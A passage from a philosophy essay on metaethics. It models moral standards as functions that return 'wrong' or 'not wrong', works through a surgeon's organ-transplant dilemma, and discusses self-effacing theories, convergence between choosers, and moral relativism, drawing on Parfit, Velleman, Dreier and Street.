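| She is right eight times, but word gets out and 50 frightened patients die because they avoid hospitals. | 60 | 40 | wrong | not wrong |

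If Ana starts from L, applying L to itself may lead her to keep it or reject it, depending on how well she calculates and how other people react. If exactly two of the ten beliefs are correct, the figures are equal and L returns "not wrong" for both options.

M returns "not wrong" for both options in every row. Adopting L leads Ana to kill people as a means later on, and M returns "wrong" for those killings, but the adoption itself kills nobody. So if she starts from M, her standard permits her either to keep it or to give it up. To choose, she would need a consideration that M doesn't contain.

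M* returns the same verdict as M on Ana's choice, because so few lives depend on it. But suppose a health ministry is choosing a rule for 1,000 surgeons in the situation described by the first row. If it adopts L, 10,000 people die. If it adopts M, 40,000 die. Adopting M* also leads to 40,000 deaths, because each surgeon's cases involve only six lives, and M* agrees with M in such cases. The ministry's own decision involves far more than 1,000 lives, so M* agrees with L about it, and returns "wrong" for adopting M* and "not wrong" for adopting L.

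A function can be the referent of "wrong" even if it returns "wrong" for its own adoption. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit called a theory self-effacing if it implies that people should try to believe some other theory, and argued that this doesn't show the theory to be false. L can be the correct standard for judging acts and still be a terrible guide for a surgeon who overestimates her own judgement. In the second row, Ana does nothing wrong by L's standard when she adopts M. But on the one occasion when a killing really would have saved five people, M leads her to refuse, and L returns "wrong" for the refusal.

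Self-endorsement proves just as little. Suppose a function Z returns "wrong" only for the act of adopting a function other than Z. Z endorses itself in all circumstances, yet it permits murder. The check is useful to Ana when she is deciding how to live, since she would want to know that living by L will lead to deaths, but it doesn't help an investigator find out what her word refers to.

### When different choosers would agree

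People who start from different functions may still adopt the same one. In the second row, a chooser who starts from L has to switch to M to avoid doing wrong, and one who starts from M is free to stay there, so both can end up living by M. In the first row, the L-chooser stays with L, and the M-chooser may switch to L but doesn't have to. Whether they converge depends on ordinary facts about hospitals and on how the M-chooser decides between options that her standard permits.

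Bargaining could also produce agreement. If Bob and Sally each care only about their own survival, and neither knows who will need organs and who will be healthy enough to supply them, they might both accept whatever rule gives them the best chance of living. That could be L if surgeons are reliable and M if they aren't. Someone who knew she was healthy would have less reason to accept L.

Neither kind of agreement shows that the choosers originally meant the same thing by "wrong". The L-chooser who adopts M to save lives may still think that a perfectly reliable surgeon would do nothing wrong by killing one patient for five. Agreement would be more significant if people who started from different functions came to the same one through arguments and new facts, without bargaining or pressure. Jackson hopes for this kind of convergence, and realists could explain it by saying that people were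 discovering something. Street could accept it too, as a sign that human standpoints have more in common than they seem. If people instead settled into groups with different functions, as the speaker relativist would expect, the realist would have to explain why one group had done worse at finding the truth.

### Choosing a standard doesn't make it right

The choice of function may depend on the chooser, but it doesn't follow that her choosing a function makes it right. In *Foundations for Moral Relativism* (LibreTexts), J. David Velleman discusses a dispute in which the Kikuyu say that there is nothing wrong with female circumcision and the Mbuti say that there is. A relativist can hold that both speak truly, because the Kikuyu are talking about what is wrong-for-the-Kikuyu and the Mbuti about what is wrong-for-the-Mbuti. But Velleman points out that, besides denying that there is a universal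 standard, relativists must claim that being wrong-for-the-Mbuti is a way of being morally wrong. A community's table manners also apply only to that community, and breaking them is not usually immoral.

The same extra step is necessary for a single chooser. Let S(c) be the function that chooser c selects. The claim that the selection depends on the chooser means that S(c) differs from person to person. The claim that whatever anyone selects is right goes further, because it means that an act is wrong if and only if S(c) returns "wrong" for it. Ana selects M before the pill and K afterwards. The first claim describes that change, while the second implies that murder stopped being wrong when she swallowed the pill, and that she couldn't have chosen badly at either time.

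Few philosophers who give the chooser a role accept the second claim. For Dreier, an idealised version of the speaker's moral system determines the reference, so a speaker who chooses hastily can pick the wrong function. On Street's view, Ana would be mistaken if she picked L on an impulse that conflicted with her other values. Yudkowsky's first calculator computes the sum of 2 and 3 because somebody chose to press those keys, but the sum is 5 regardless of what anyone chooses.
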